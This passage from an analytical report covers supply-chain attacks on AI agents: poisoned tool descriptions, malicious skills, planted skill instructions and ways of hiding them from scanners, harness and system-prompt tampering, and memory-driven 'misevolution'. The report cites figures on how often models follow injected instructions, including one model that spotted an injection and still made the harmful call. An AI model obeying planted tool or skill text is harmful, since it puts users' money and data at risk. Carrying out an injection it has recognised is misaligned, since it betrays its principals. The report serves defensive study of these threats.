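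Attacks that changed a detail of a requested action, such as the recipient, succeeded 46.7% of the time, more often than attacks that added a separate action. This is a problem for the office assistant, because a forger wants to change one number in an otherwise normal payment.

An effective malicious description had to state when to act, what to do and why the action was supposedly necessary. Hostile commands from an older benchmark, which stated only what to do, succeeded 0.1% of the time on a model where the purpose-built attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time. Models rarely detected the attacks. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases.

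Newer models can do much better. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attacks on 18 models, using the eleven frameworks and a direct connection with no framework. The attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time overall, but the rate depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
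| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of its 530 runs, citing the poisoned description. A newer model isn't always safer, as the two Mistral models show. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model said it had found a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

Most frameworks made little difference on average. Attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time with eight of them, compared with 25.3% with the direct connection. Pydantic AI had a lower rate of 16.6% because it rejects two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 of the 45 attacks. As with harnesses in general, the differences were large for particular models. The rate for Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points across the eight similar frameworks and the direct connection.

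The 22.9% figure mostly counts harmful requests rather than completed thefts. The attacker's test server received traffic in about 8% of all scored runs and the planted secret in about 3%. However, many of the other harmful requests went to dummy tools on the malicious server that only recorded the call. A real attacker running that server would have received whatever the call contained. The low rates for the best models may also understate their vulnerability, because all the attacks used or extended published techniques, which the models may have encountered in training, and nobody adapted the attacks to a particular model.

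Better models also can't fix weaknesses in how agents register tools. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested tools that web pages offer to visiting agents. One misleading description succeeded 35% of the time against an older group of models and 17% of the time against a newer group. Two attacks that relied on the registration process still succeeded 94% and 100% of the time against the newer group.

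### Malicious servers found in public

The best-documented case is postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the service Postmark. The security company Koi found that the package's first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, released on September 17, 2025, added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package, which impersonated the company. *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in OSV's public database of software vulnerabilities, confirms that the package turned malicious in version 1.0.16.

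Koi estimated that about 300 organizations were using the package and that it was diverting 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but these numbers rest on guesses about how many downloads were in active use. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports about 1,643 total downloads and a first upload on September 15. The 15 clean versions therefore appeared within about two days, which undermines Koi's description of a tool that had earned trust over months.

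If the office assistant had used this package, the model would have requested an ordinary email to an ordinary recipient and received an ordinary confirmation. Deleting the package from the public site did not remove it from computers that already had it.

In December, The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reported a more recent case, in which servers posed as helpers for two cryptocurrency exchanges. The security firm Apiiro found that their malware started before the agent called any tool, so asking the user to approve each call would not have stopped it. The malware replaced cryptocurrency addresses that users copied with the attackers' own, which had received about $49,900, though that sum may not equal victims' losses. The attackers also used what looked like more than 1,200 fake accounts to make the projects seem popular, and one project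 came first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might run.

Both cases used hostile code and needed no hidden instructions to the model. Kraishan's scan found no openly poisoned tool descriptions either, although it recovered tool definitions from only about a third of the code repositories and could not detect disguised instructions. Tool poisoning works in the laboratory, but there is little evidence so far that attackers commonly use it in public servers.

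### The comparison with ordinary software supply chains

These incidents support the view that tool servers pose the same supply-chain risk as any third-party software. Attackers have long impersonated publishers, faked popularity and hidden malicious code in updates. A server on the user's computer runs with the user's permissions, so its author can steal files without influencing the model. Kraishan notes that older package catalogs responded to such attacks with unchangeable versions, proof of a package's origin and warnings about withdrawn releases. The same measures would help tool registries.

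Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about tool poisoning and related weaknesses to four organizations, which rejected all five. Microsoft replied that its documentation treats MCP servers as trusted. The company deepset said that users should vet them like any other outside service. LangChain said that its library is supposed to pass on a server's information unchanged.

This position makes sense for a server on the user's own computer, but is much weaker for a remote one. In ordinary software, a remote weather service receives the name of a city and returns a forecast. It might return a wrong forecast, but it cannot use the company's bank account. If an agent has both a weather tool and a payment tool, the weather tool's description enters the same context as the payment tool's and can include an instruction about payments. In the *MCPTox* attacks, the poisoned tool never ran and legitimate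 tools did the harm, so the attacker used authority that nobody had given to the poisoned tool. Chu traces every attack on tool use in a survey of 116 papers to one cause, called "principal trust inversion", which roughly means that an agent treats a tool's text as if it had the user's authority.

Attack success rates differ so much between models that a firm could also become far more exposed to hostile descriptions by switching to a cheaper model, even if it changed none of its tools. Scanning descriptions for suspicious wording helps only partly, because useful descriptions also contain instructions. A simple scanner built by Shaikh and Montaruli caught 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, six of them for legitimate references to another tool.

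Hostile output is the hardest to treat as a supply-chain problem, because it doesn't require a bad supplier. The mail tool that delivered the forged Brandt Timber message could have been genuine, up to date and free of flaws. Vetting it would not have stopped the hidden instruction, because the tool is meant to deliver the text of emails.

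## Skill libraries: installed instructions and code

The furniture maker's assistant gets its procedure for paying invoices from a five-line skill. One line is an instruction to compare the account number on the invoice with the one in the assistant's notes. If someone deletes that line, the tools still work, and their descriptions and the assistant's notes are still accurate, but the assistant may pay whatever account is listed on the invoice.

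### What a package contains and when the agent reads it

A skill's folder can hold scripts and reference files as well as its SKILL.md file. For example, the invoice skill might include a script that extracts account numbers from PDF files and a page about foreign tax rates. The agent loads only the names and descriptions of its skills at first, and loads a skill's full instructions when the model selects it. Those instructions may direct the agent to read other files in the folder, open web pages, or run the scripts.

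Loading skills in stages saves a lot of context space. Fifty skills with 40-word descriptions take up 2,000 words, while their full instructions might run to 100,000. But the model then chooses a skill by reading only a small part of the text it will follow. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for controlling what skills can do, points out that this choice often depends on the model's judgment, with no separate program to control loading.

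Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, propose a safety condition for this step. Let x_t be the agent's state at step t and g its current goal. A(x_t, g) equals 1 if the skill should load and 0 if it should not. The condition is

A(x_t, g) = 1 ⟹ T_s ⊆ T_permitted(x_t)

where T_s is the set of tools the skill declares and T_permitted is the set the agent may use in that state. In words, a skill may load only if the agent already has permission to use every tool the skill declares. This would stop a skill for formatting letters from bringing in a payment tool. It would not protect the invoice skill, which uses the same tools with or without the deleted line.

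### Why a skill is different from a tool

A tool performs an operation when the model calls it. A skill affects the agent earlier, because it contains instructions on what to read, in what order to work and when the job is done. Badhe and colleagues note that a deployer can check a tool's inputs against its schema before use, but can verify a skill only in part.

According to The Hacker News (2026), an agent gives a skill roughly the same authority as a user's request. The attacks on tool registries showed that tool descriptions can also contain instructions, but a description that tells the agent how to use a different tool is a warning sign. The same instruction looks normal in a skill, because skills are supposed to direct the agent's use of other tools.

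Skills often have wide access too. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) says they run directly in the user's environment, with full permission to read and write files, use the network and run commands. Snyk, a security company, says that skills for the OpenClaw agent can also reach stored passwords, send messages and use the agent's persistent memory. In documentation quoted in ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, Anthropic strongly recommends using skills only from trusted sources.

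A deployer can reduce this access by giving the agent fewer tools. If the office assistant has no tool for running scripts, it can't run a malicious script in a skill's folder. But a malicious sentence in SKILL.md could still lead it to misuse the payment tool.

### Surveys of public marketplaces

Anthropic published its skill format as an open standard in December 2025, and HiddenLayer, a security company, reports that OpenAI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot soon adopted it. By mid-2026, SkillsMP, one of the largest marketplaces, listed more than 1.4 million skills. Snyk found that, in early 2026, an author needed only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account to publish on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw.

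A malicious skill is one whose author means to harm the user or a third party. A vulnerable skill has a flaw that someone else could exploit, such as instructions that leave a password in a readable file. The largest percentages in the surveys usually describe flaws or suspicious features rather than confirmed malice.

In February, VirusTotal (2026), a Google service that scans suspicious files, used an AI model to examine what 3,016 OpenClaw skills did, such as downloading and running outside code. VirusTotal distinguished careless authors from hostile ones, since both may use the same mechanism. Socket, another security company, said that VirusTotal had found hundreds of skills with malicious characteristics and that 314 malicious skills came from a single publisher.

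Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at Snyk analyzed 3,984 skills from major marketplaces in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Technical Report, 2026). They confirmed 76 malicious payloads and separately found that 13.4% of the skills had at least one critical security issue. At least eight skills that they had confirmed by hand as malicious were still on ClawHub when they published the report.

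The OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA published a much larger dataset, covering the latest public versions of 67,453 skills. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, reports the marketplace's final verdict on each skill and the results of several scanners. ClawHub judged 206 skills malicious and 25,504 suspicious. The dataset is not meant to estimate how common malicious skills are, and it may omit ones that ClawHub had already removed.

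In October, VirusTotal analyzed 35,878 skills it received for scanning. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) counts 6,637 of them as malicious, based on harmful code or instructions that its automated analysis flagged.

| Survey | Sample | Basis for calling a skill malicious | Malicious | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal, February | 3,016 OpenClaw skills | AI analysis of what the package does | Hundreds | 314 malicious skills from one publisher |
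| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 skills from major marketplaces | Confirmed malicious payload | 76 (1.9%) | 13.4% with a critical security issue |
| *ClawHub Security Signals* | Latest public versions of 67,453 skills | ClawHub's final verdict | 206 (0.3%) | 25,504 (37.8%) suspicious |
| VirusTotal, October | 35,878 submitted skills | Automated analysis of code and instructions | 6,637 (18.5%) | 62% of the malicious skills had no malicious code |

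VirusTotal's 18.5% figure counts submissions, and people often submit files because they already suspect them, so it doesn't measure the chance that a marketplace skill is malicious. ClawHub's 0.3% is probably closer to what a user would encounter there, although that figure depends on how well the marketplace's own checks work. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* reports a similar estimate of about 1 in 300 from the security company ESET. If that rate held for all 1.4 million skills on SkillsMP, about 4,700 of them would be malicious.

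So many skills count as "suspicious" that the term reveals little about their developers' intentions. *Trust No Skill*, from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, compared what skills claimed to do with what their code and instructions did, and found that most deviated from their declared behavior. Some of these deviations may be attacks, but others could arise when a developer adds a feature and forgets to update the description.

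### Malicious skills without malicious code

VirusTotal's most useful result is that in 62% of the malicious skills, about 4,100, the harmful part was a plain-language instruction in the documentation. One skill retrieved statistics from the World Health Organization and ended with an instruction to report malaria incidence in Nigeria as zero whatever the data showed. Another helped write sales emails and included an instruction to send a hidden copy of each one to an outside address. An antivirus program that looks for malicious code would detect neither instruction.

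In those two skills, the instruction came after hundreds of blank lines, which was unusual. VirusTotal found deliberate concealment in only 90 of the 6,637 malicious skills. In 56, the instruction followed a long gap, in 28 it was in a comment that web pages don't display, and in six it used invisible characters. These are minimum counts, and a few of the skills were demonstrations with harmless instructions. In most of the other malicious skills, a person who read the files would have seen the harmful instruction, although it might have looked routine.

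Removing a skill does not always undo its effects. VirusTotal found skills containing instructions for the agent to write to its persistent memory, where the entries can remain after the user deletes the skill.

Attackers have also made skills malicious after publishing them. In August 2026, researchers at Zenity Labs described a campaign on skills.sh, a marketplace run by Vercel. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the attackers copied existing skills and later added code that stole credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, though that number doesn't show how many people lost anything. Vercel and Microsoft removed the malicious skills, but users still had to delete their own copies.

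### The AIR test

In June 2026, the security company AIR showed that the files in a skill don't have to change. Its researchers, Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo, created a skill called brand-landingpage, mainly for people without technical training. It interviewed users about their brand and then built a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. They said they prepared the skill in less than an hour.

AIR proposed the skill to a popular collection on the code-sharing site GitHub, which had 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, or users' marks of approval. The collection's maintainers accepted it after a few days. AIR also promoted the skill with an Instagram advertisement. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill as safe.

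The package contained no malicious code. It sent the agent to a web page for instructions on setting up Stitch. The page's address looked like it belonged to the product, but AIR controlled it. After the skill passed the checks, AIR changed the page so that agents following it would collect the user's email address and send it to AIR. AIR limited the test to this, but a criminal could have put other instructions there. By AIR's count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts.

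Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, independently checked part of this account. The proposal, the maintainers' review and the skill file were public on GitHub, and the file was still there in September. These records show that the maintainers accepted a skill that relied on an outside address, but not how many agents followed the changed page. The figure of 26,000 comes only from AIR.

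AIR has a commercial interest in the result, which is a reason to be cautious about the number of agents. It sells what it calls a firewall for agents, and Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, written by an investor, says that AIR released its own skill scanner on the same day as a later piece of research. The weakness does not depend on that number, because anyone can read the skill and see that it contains an instruction for the agent to follow a page whose owner can change it.

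In the later research, AIR reported finding 925 public skills that relied on web addresses nobody owned any longer. It registered the addresses and said this gave it control of about 134,000 agents that had installed the skills. If that is right, even an honest author can leave a skill's users exposed by letting an address expire.

### Why scanning the package is not enough

Let P be the files in a skill's package and D_t the content of an outside page at time t. A scanner that reads only the package gives a verdict that depends on P:

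verdict = f(P)

The agent's context, however, contains text from both P and D_t. When AIR changed the page, D_t changed but P did not, so the scanners would have returned the same result and a hash of the package would still have matched. A scanner could follow the link and read the page, but it would check only what the page contained at the time of the scan.

If the scanner rejected every skill that relies on outside instructions, it would block many useful ones. Hoppe notes that the instructions in AIR's skill were good practice for software that changes often. They told the agent to consult the current documentation, install what was missing and spare the user the details, and the only thing wrong was the address. AIR has counted more than 17,800 public add-ons that rely on untrusted outside sources of instructions, though most of those sources may be harmless.

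Scanners also have trouble with the package itself. *ClawHub Security Signals* reports that NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which examines instructions and declared abilities, flagged 75.3% of the skills ClawHub judged suspicious but only 6.8% of those it judged malicious. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills ClawHub judged malicious. Each scanner looks for different evidence, so a clean result from one is weak evidence that the other would find nothing. Because ClawHub's verdicts draw on the scanners' results, these percentages don't measure accuracy against an independent standard.

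Researchers have also bypassed scanners deliberately. The security company Trail of Bits reports in *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) that it found several ways past Cisco's scanner, and it submitted changes to strengthen the scanner. Scanning is still worthwhile because it requires few resources and catches known malware, but a clean scan cannot show that a skill will remain safe after installation.

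### SkillGuard's permissions

Since a scan happens before a skill runs, Pan and colleagues designed SkillGuard in 2026 to add checks during the run. They modeled it on Android, which requires each app to declare what it needs to access. Each skill gets a manifest, a file listing permissions such as reading files, sending data to a website or installing software. Each permission is set to allow, deny or ask the user, and can also be limited, for example to one folder.

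When the agent tries to use a tool, SkillGuard identifies the permission needed and compares it with the manifest. SkillGuard blocks an action that has no matching permission. If the user has to decide, they can allow the action once, allow it for the session or refuse it. A single command can do many things, so a separate AI agent first examines commands and the scripts they refer to, and works out which permissions they need.

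For example, suppose the manifest for a document-editing skill allows it to read files but not to send data to websites. Someone adds a step that appears to make a backup but uploads the document to an outside server. SkillGuard examines the backup script, finds that it needs a permission the manifest doesn't include, and blocks it.

Pan and colleagues tested 50 skills on three agents. Each skill had a safe version and two altered ones, one with an obvious harmful instruction and one with the instruction disguised as part of the normal work. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded and how often the agents completed the legitimate task, with and without SkillGuard. The researchers measured task completion only with the disguised instructions present.

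| Agent and model | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

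SkillGuard cut successful attacks by about 40% to 50% overall, but the choice of agent made a bigger difference. Claude Code without SkillGuard was far safer than Gemini CLI with it, partly because Claude Code refused suspicious instructions more often and partly because it completed fewer complicated tasks of any kind, including the attacker's. Since each agent used a different model, the test can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

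With SkillGuard, Codex completed eight fewer of its 41 legitimate tasks, probably because SkillGuard blocked some steps that the manifests did not cover. The agents used 24.7% more tokens on average. Codex's average run rose from 190 to 365 seconds because it tended to make a new plan after each refusal. Claude Code's average fell from 338 to 193 seconds because it often stopped when SkillGuard blocked an attack. That reduction would not occur with a safe skill, so these times are a poor guide to everyday use.

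The test did not measure the burden on users, because the researchers automatically approved every permission request that a manifest had declared. In a separate study of marketplace skills, they classed about 53% of the permissions as dangerous, and SkillGuard is supposed to ask the user about permissions at that level. Pan and colleagues argue that real users would refuse some suspicious requests and so stop more attacks. But users who see many routine requests may start approving them without reading them.

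The manifests also gave SkillGuard an advantage that it might not have in a public marketplace. Two researchers wrote them from the safe version of each skill, so the manifests listed only the permissions that version needed. This reasonably tests the case where an attacker alters someone else's skill. But an attacker who publishes a new skill would also write its manifest, and could request whatever permissions the attack required. For instance, AIR could have declared access to its own web address, and a user who wanted the landing page might well have approved it.

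Some attacks succeeded because they needed no extra permissions. One altered email skill forwarded every message in the inbox to an outside address, with the same permissions it needed for ordinary sending. Another changed politically sensitive words in a document that the agent was already allowed to edit. Pan and colleagues suggest narrower permissions, such as a list of websites a skill may contact. Those could stop some hidden uploads, but they would not help the furniture maker if someone removed the line about comparing account numbers. The assistant would still read the mail, search its notes and make a payment, which the invoice skill is supposed to do.

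## Harness code and system prompts: changes by the operator, an insider or an attacker

SkillGuard's permissions and the furniture maker's €2,500 limit work only if the harness applies them before it runs a tool call. Anyone who can edit the harness can remove such checks, and anyone who can edit the system prompt can change the instructions the model starts from. In the best-documented incidents, the change came from inside the company that ran the system.

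### What the harness decides

The harness makes several decisions at every step that the model normally can't override. In the office assistant, they might look like this:

| Decision | What the harness does | What one bad edit could do |
|---|---|---|
| What enters the context | Includes the supplier's note when the model searches for it | Leave out the note, so the model has no account number to compare |
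| Which calls need approval | Blocks payments above €2,500 | Raise the limit to €250,000 |
| What goes into the log | Records the account number of every payment | Drop the account number, so nobody can trace a wrong payment |
| When to retry | Repeats a failed call to the bank | Repeat a call that was only slow, and pay an invoice twice |
| When to stop | Ends the turn when the model requests no more tools | End it early, before the model has recorded the payment |

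Logging determines what a deployer can find out later. InfoQ (2026) describes complaints that Claude Code passed work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expected, and that only the detailed log showed this. A company that had approved Claude Code with one model might not have noticed that another was doing part of the work.

### How many users one edit reaches

A false note in the furniture maker's memory store affects only the furniture maker. A change to the harness can affect every customer of the company that makes it. The earlier sum for exposures, E = r × n, then needs another factor:

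E = u × r × n

In this formula, u is the number of deployments that receive the edit, r is the share of tasks it affects, and n is the number of tasks in each deployment. The forged Brandt Timber record produced one exposure every two weeks. If 2,000 firms each gave the same office assistant 50 tasks a week, a harness edit that affected every task would produce 100,000 exposures a week.

There are exceptions in both directions. A memory store that many users share can spread a false entry widely, and a deployer who edits its own system prompt changes only its own agent. A harness maker can release an update to a few customers first, but if it releases to everyone at once, a mistake reaches all of them before anyone has had time to notice it.

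### Two incidents with Grok's system prompt

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites a user who had asked about a baseball player's salary. The replies stopped within a few hours.

xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14. The new text directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made the edit got around it. The company promised to publish its prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

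xAI did not name the person or explain how the edit got past the review. One of Grok's own replies blamed a rogue employee, but a model has no special knowledge of who edited its prompt, so that reply is not evidence. xAI's promise to restrict its employees is a better reason to suspect an insider. There had also been an earlier case. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025), an xAI co-founder said in February that an employee had pushed through an unapproved prompt change, after Grok briefly suppressed sources about Musk and Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Two such edits in about three months suggest that staff could simply skip the review.

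The July incident was more serious, and xAI described it as an accident. According to the company's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code that runs before the bot restored a set of retired instructions at about 11 p.m. on July 7. Grok then posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. xAI staff noticed the next morning, and the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot.

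xAI looked for the cause by removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behavior stopped, a method called ablation. It blamed three lines. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. Each might look harmless to a reviewer, but xAI said that together they led Grok to go along with hateful posts in the same thread. The company deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

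xAI had promised in May to publish its prompts, and this did not prevent the July failure. A published prompt helps outsiders only if it contains everything the harness puts in front of the model. Here, an update elsewhere in the code changed the instructions.

xAI blamed the prompt rather than the language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, but others disputed this explanation, including, in part, the company's owner. Maginative (2025) quotes a post in which Musk said he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt and complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". PolitiFact points to xAI's deliberate edits just before the incident, which told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The historian Angus Johnston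 called the company's explanation "easily falsified", according to a TechCrunch article reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Grok had also posted some Nazi references without any prompting from users, which is hard to explain if it was only copying their tone.

xAI and Musk could both be partly right. An ablation compares π_θ(a | c) with and without a line in the context c, while the weights θ stay the same. It can show that the line mattered for this model, but not that the model's training played no part. The same three lines might have had little effect on a model that was less inclined to produce such material. The incident is good evidence that a small change in instructions can alter a chatbot's public behavior within hours, and weaker evidence that the old instructions were the whole cause.

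### Three changes to Claude Code

The most detailed account of well-intentioned harness changes is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026. Users had complained for weeks that Claude was getting worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code, which also affected two related products. Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected.

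In the first change, on March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. Anthropic told users about the change, and they could undo it with one command, but most stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7 after more complaints.

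The second was a bug in what enters the context. Claude Code normally sends the model its own earlier reasoning, so that it can see why it took each action. On March 26, Anthropic released an update that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it cleared the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had started, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Before the furniture maker's assistant requested a payment, a bug like this could delete the model's conclusion that the account number looked wrong.

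This bug got past human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions when Anthropic tried to reproduce it. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released the fix on April 10. It later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

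The third change, on April 16, added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. When Anthropic ran a wider set of tests, one showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company removed the instruction on April 20.

At least one of the three changes was active on 41 of the 47 days between March 4 and April 20. The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like ordinary variation at first. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems, and the company credits users who sent in specific examples. It has since promised to test every system prompt change on each model, release risky changes gradually and have more staff use the same version as the public.

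This was a quality problem, with no attacker and no reported theft, and the account comes from the company that made the mistakes, though it is unflattering. If an accidental bug in the context code can survive all these checks for two weeks, a deliberate one that affected only certain invoices might last longer. InfoQ quotes a user who objected that Anthropic had changed the system prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one. The same objection applies to safety tests run before a prompt change.

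### What frequent releases do to a single approval

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding harness, with the same model. Each release attempted 50 software repair tasks twice. The success rate did not improve significantly across releases, but later ones used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Every code change that the researchers identified as the source of a specific decline had passed the project's automated checks, which test whether the program runs correctly but not how well a model works inside it.

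Changes to the code that manages context or communicates with the model were the most likely to accompany a decline in the number of bugs the agent fixed. Changes to security components looked much safer only because they had little effect on that number. An update that removed the approval step for payments could leave it unchanged.

The same study counted releases between March 2025 and February 2026 for five open-source harnesses and two older programming tools:

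| Software | Releases per week | Median time between releases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 18.0 | 0.12 days |
| Codex | 12.4 | 0.19 days |
| Gemini CLI | 10.3 | 0.20 days |
| Qwen Code | 10.0 | 0.59 days |
| OpenHands CLI | 1.5 | 5.06 days |
| VS Code | 0.8 | 6.99 days |
| GitHub CLI | 0.6 | 11.31 days |

Only OpenCode averages more than two releases a day, although Liu and Han cite these figures as evidence that popular harnesses do. The counts also seem to include test builds that most customers never install. Qwen Code had 288 releases in 201 days, but only about 43 were stable versions, or 1.5 a week. Claude Code isn't in the table because its source code is not public, but its version numbers show roughly how often it changes. Anthropic fixed the reasoning bug in version 2.1.101 on April 10 and had reached version 2.1.116 ten days later.

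Even the slower rate soon makes an approval out of date. Suppose each release has a probability p of introducing a serious fault, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the next k releases does so is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each release has a 1% chance (p) of introducing a fault and a firm tests its assistant once every 12 weeks, then 1.5 releases a week means 18 releases (k) between tests and a chance of about 17% that at least one introduces a fault. At 18 releases a week, k is 216 and the chance is about 89%. The value of p is invented, and small releases are probably less risky than large ones. A later release may also repair the fault before the next test, in which case the firm would never learn that it had been exposed.

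A single test is also a weak check on the version tested. Liu and Han cite earlier work in which one unchanged agent's scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 percentage points across ten runs. That variation could easily hide a drop like the one from Anthropic's word limit.

Approving an agent therefore means little unless the approval names the exact version of the harness and prompt, and someone retests the agent when either changes. A firm can refuse updates, but it then misses security fixes, and it can't refuse changes to a prompt on the provider's servers. It may not even know that something has changed. Ben Sghaier and colleagues show a Qwen Code session in which an update was installed without any action by the user. They also found that people who notice worse results after an update usually blame the model.

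### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of the company's own AI tools played a part. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarizes the exchange's report on the attack, which took five months:

1. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a developer tool containing malware. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then, the attackers had learned about the engineer's duties and colleagues.
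2. In September, they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, on a recruitment site. After several fake interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test that also contained malware.
3. On October 20, the attackers used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
4. On October 29, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. They emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes, and then took bitcoin and other currencies.

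The theft continued for nearly four hours, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). By November 3, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that Binance rebuilt its systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

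In the third step, the AI tool helped the attackers move from one employee's computer to the systems of two others. The timeline fits at least two kinds of attack. The attackers may have altered the tool's instructions or code, which would make this a harness compromise. Or they may have used the unchanged tool through the engineer's account, in which case the weakness was the authority the tool had. Nothing in the timeline involves stealing or altering a model's weights.

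It is also impossible to say from this outline how much of the loss depended on the tool. All $6.3 billion went through a chain of events that included it, so in that sense the whole loss did. But the amount that depended on the tool in a causal sense is

D = L × (1 − q)

where L is the total loss and q is the chance that the attackers would have stolen the same amount without the tool. They had already spent months on the attack and had control of an employee's computer, so q could be high. If the AI tool was the only practical route to the wallet developers' systems, q could be close to zero.

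The final step did not need the AI tool, as far as the timeline shows. Nine days after the attackers took over the developers' systems, the signing service accepted a script from someone with stolen credentials. If the service had required approval from a second person on a separate computer, control of those systems might not have been enough to empty the wallets.

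## Agents that rewrite their own memory, tools and workflows

People made the changes to Grok and Claude Code, but many agents also change their own outer layers during normal work. They save lessons from past tasks, write new tools and revise the order of their steps. **Drift** is a change in behavior that results from these revisions, with no attacker and no change to the weights. **Tampering** is a change that someone causes without permission, as the forger did with Brandt Timber's account number.

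Suppose instead that three of the furniture maker's suppliers really do change banks. Each time, the assistant notices that the account number on the invoice doesn't match its notes and asks the bookkeeper, who confirms the new number and complains about the delay. The assistant then saves a note: "If a supplier's account number has changed, update it and pay. The bookkeeper prefers not to be asked." Nobody forged anything, and all three payments were correct. But the next forger only has to send an invoice with a new account number, without hiding an instruction in it.

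### Memory and good feedback

An agent that learns from experience typically saves feedback along with records of past tasks. The feedback shows whether someone was pleased with an action, which may not mean the action was right. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, September 2025) calls harmful changes from this kind of learning "misevolution" and tests for them in memory, tools and workflows.

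The researchers first tested memory with SE-Agent, a coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through the software problems in SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and summarized the strategies it had used. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of requests without the strategies in its context and 54.4% with them, while the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

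The second test had 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each consisted of a history of actions and ratings, followed by a new request. With these histories, seven leading models gave unsafe answers 71.8% of the time on average, compared with 0% without memory. In one case, a user said they had been shot, and a medical agent told them to take deep breaths.

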